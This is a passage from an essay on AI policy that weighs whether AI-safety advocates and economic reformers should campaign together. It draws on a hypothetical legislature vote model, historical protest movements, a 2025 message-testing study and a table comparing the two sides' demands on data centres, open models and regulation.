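Safety advocates worry instead that extinction risk will disappear from the programme. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that a popular movement would have to address everybody's concerns and might end up dropping the one he considers central. He thinks popular demands, such as a halt to data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. He also thinks the safety movement's best assets are its experts' credibility and the vague public support for regulation, and that a clumsy campaign could damage both. Opposition to data centres has started to face the charge of distraction too. In August the *Atlantic* published Rogé Karma's article "Data Centers Are a Distraction".

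McCoy replied that Congress will legislate about AI anyway, and that organized groups will shape the result. He said that people worried about jobs and surveillance can also worry about a rogue machine, and that safety advocates who stay out of politics will have no say. John Sherman, who runs a campaign about extinction risk, calls issues like jobs and surveillance side roads to the same destination.

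A hypothetical legislature shows why both Leicht and McCoy could be right. Of its 100 members, 35 want both a ban on superintelligence and a public fund, 20 want only the ban, 10 want only the fund and 35 want neither. If the two proposals are voted on separately, the ban passes with 55 votes and the fund fails with 45. If they are combined in one bill, it could get anywhere from 35 to 65 votes, depending on how many of the 30 members who want only one proposal would accept the other to get it.

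Safety advocates and socialists can agree on every aim and still disagree about tactics. In this legislature, a safety advocate should want separate bills, while a socialist can get the fund only through a joint bill. The 35 members who want both the ban and the fund could insist on a joint bill by refusing to support the ban alone, but they would risk a catastrophe to get a better distribution of income. With different numbers, the positions would be reversed, and the safety advocates would need the socialists' votes to pass the ban.

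Sanders has put his fund and his ban in separate bills, which is in effect the arrangement that suits safety advocates. But his moratorium on data centres ties economic and safety issues together, since it would end only after Congress had dealt with jobs, privacy and the future of humanity.

The 1963 March on Washington is an American precedent for a joint programme. The march was for "Jobs and Freedom", and its organizers demanded civil rights laws, a large federal jobs programme and a minimum wage of $2 an hour. Union members helped to fill the crowd. The campaign won the Civil Rights Act the following year, but the minimum wage did not reach $2 until 1974, when inflation had eroded much of its value.

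Lovely cites as a precedent the Nuclear Freeze movement of the early 1980s, which he credits with turning President Reagan towards arms control. It demanded only that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. People who disagreed on other issues could support it, and up to a million of them marched in New York in June 1982. Reagan opposed the freeze, but in 1987 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. Gorbachev probably deserves as much credit as the marchers. In any case, the movement is a better argument for a narrow campaign to stop superintelligence than for a programme that also changes who owns the economy.

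### What makes people act?

A movement needs supporters before it can debate the content of its bills. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each person saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets. This method forces people to set priorities, unlike most of the questions in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on extinction headlines.

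Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with everyday concerns and use them to build demand for broader regulation.

Messages about inequality also did badly. Except in some younger groups, people chose them as the least persuasive more often than as the most persuasive. The test suggests that Americans respond more readily to the possible loss of their own job than to human extinction or the distribution of wealth. A campaign that opened with the critique of capitalism might therefore do little better than one that opened with extinction.

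The jobs result has its own weakness, because people in focus groups cared a great deal about work but rarely connected the risk to their own work with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Some worried about respect as much as pay. Webb describes a friend, a software engineer, whose colleagues now ask why he doesn't just give a hard problem to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The friend still has his job, but his colleagues no longer treat him as an authority, and a tax on capital would not change that.

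The test measured which messages people preferred, and no participant had to sign a petition or attend a meeting. The ranking is also relative, so people may still care about existential risk even though it came last. Trippenbach and colleagues cite other polls in which around 60 percent of people are concerned about losing control of AI. In their own survey of five countries, a similar share, 57 percent, worry about jobs.

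They offer psychological reasons for the poor result, including a theory that people become defensive when reminded of death. That theory is shaky, because a large attempt to replicate one of its main experiments, published in 2022, found no effect. Their other explanation, that people respond to dangers they can picture from experience, is more convincing. A television film about nuclear war could move Americans in 1983 because many remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. If that is right, the Nuclear Freeze had an advantage that a campaign against superintelligence lacked in 2025.

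This may be less true now. The test took place nine months before the Hugging Face break-in and almost a year before Coxon's resignation, so its ranking could be out of date. But people's actions still fit that ranking. In March 2026, a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office drew at most a couple of hundred people. By the summer, opponents of data centres were filling town meetings across the country, and Workers Vanguard reports polls in which more than 70 percent of Americans oppose having one nearby.

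### Where the demands agree and conflict

The table compares what each side usually wants, though neither is unanimous.

| Issue | Safety advocates | Economic reformers | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and whistleblowers | Early warning of dangerous models | Evidence of how companies treat workers and users | Yes |
| Liability | A reason for developers to be careful | Compensation paid by the companies | Yes |
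| Secrecy | Protection of models from theft | Disclosure of how employers and police use AI | Mostly |
| Data centres | Control over computing power | Lower bills and local consent, or construction jobs | Partly |
| Regulator | Technical experts | Seats for workers and the public | Partly |
| Open models | No release of the most dangerous ones | An alternative to a few large companies | Often not |
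| Publicly owned AGI | Not until someone can control it | For some, a way to end drudgery | No |

The sharpest practical dispute is over open models, which anyone can download and run. Many on the left like them because a university or a union can use one without paying OpenAI. Safety advocates reply that a developer can't recall a model once people have copied it, and that users can remove its safeguards. Both sides are right, but open models would do less for workers than their supporters often suggest. Using a model to do most of an economy's jobs would take a great deal of computing power, so the owners of the data centres would still collect much of the income. A publicly owned service could give people cheap access to a powerful model without releasing it for download.

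Opponents of data centres disagree about what they want instead. Most safety advocates care about how much computing power exists and who controls it, and would accept a new data centre under strict supervision. Yudkowsky's proposed treaty depends on concentrating the world's AI hardware in a limited number of data centres. Supervision would not reassure a family that fears a nearby data centre will raise its electricity bills. Unions are also split. Those whose members build and operate the sites defend them as a source of good jobs, while other union leaders have called for a moratorium. Workers Vanguard calls for organizing the industry's employees, though many of its readers would like to stop the industry from expanding.

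Secrecy is less of an obstacle than it might seem, because what one side wants kept secret is mostly not what the other wants made public. A company can guard the files that contain its model and still publish its accident reports, government contracts and test results. A public laboratory is a harder case. If the government took over AI development and classified it as a military programme, the public would own the technology but know even less about it, and the staff might lose the right to strike or speak to reporters.

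Disagreement over the regulator may be the easiest to settle, because other industries have involved both experts and workers in regulation. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 created a commission with three members appointed after consulting employers' organizations and three after consulting unions. Later rules allowed unions to choose safety representatives with a legal right to inspect the workplace. Deaths at work fell by more than four-fifths over the next forty years, though much of the fall came from fewer people working in mines and heavy industry. An AI regulator could likewise have union seats on its board, specialists to examine the models, and employees at each laboratory with the right to inspect the work and report what they find.
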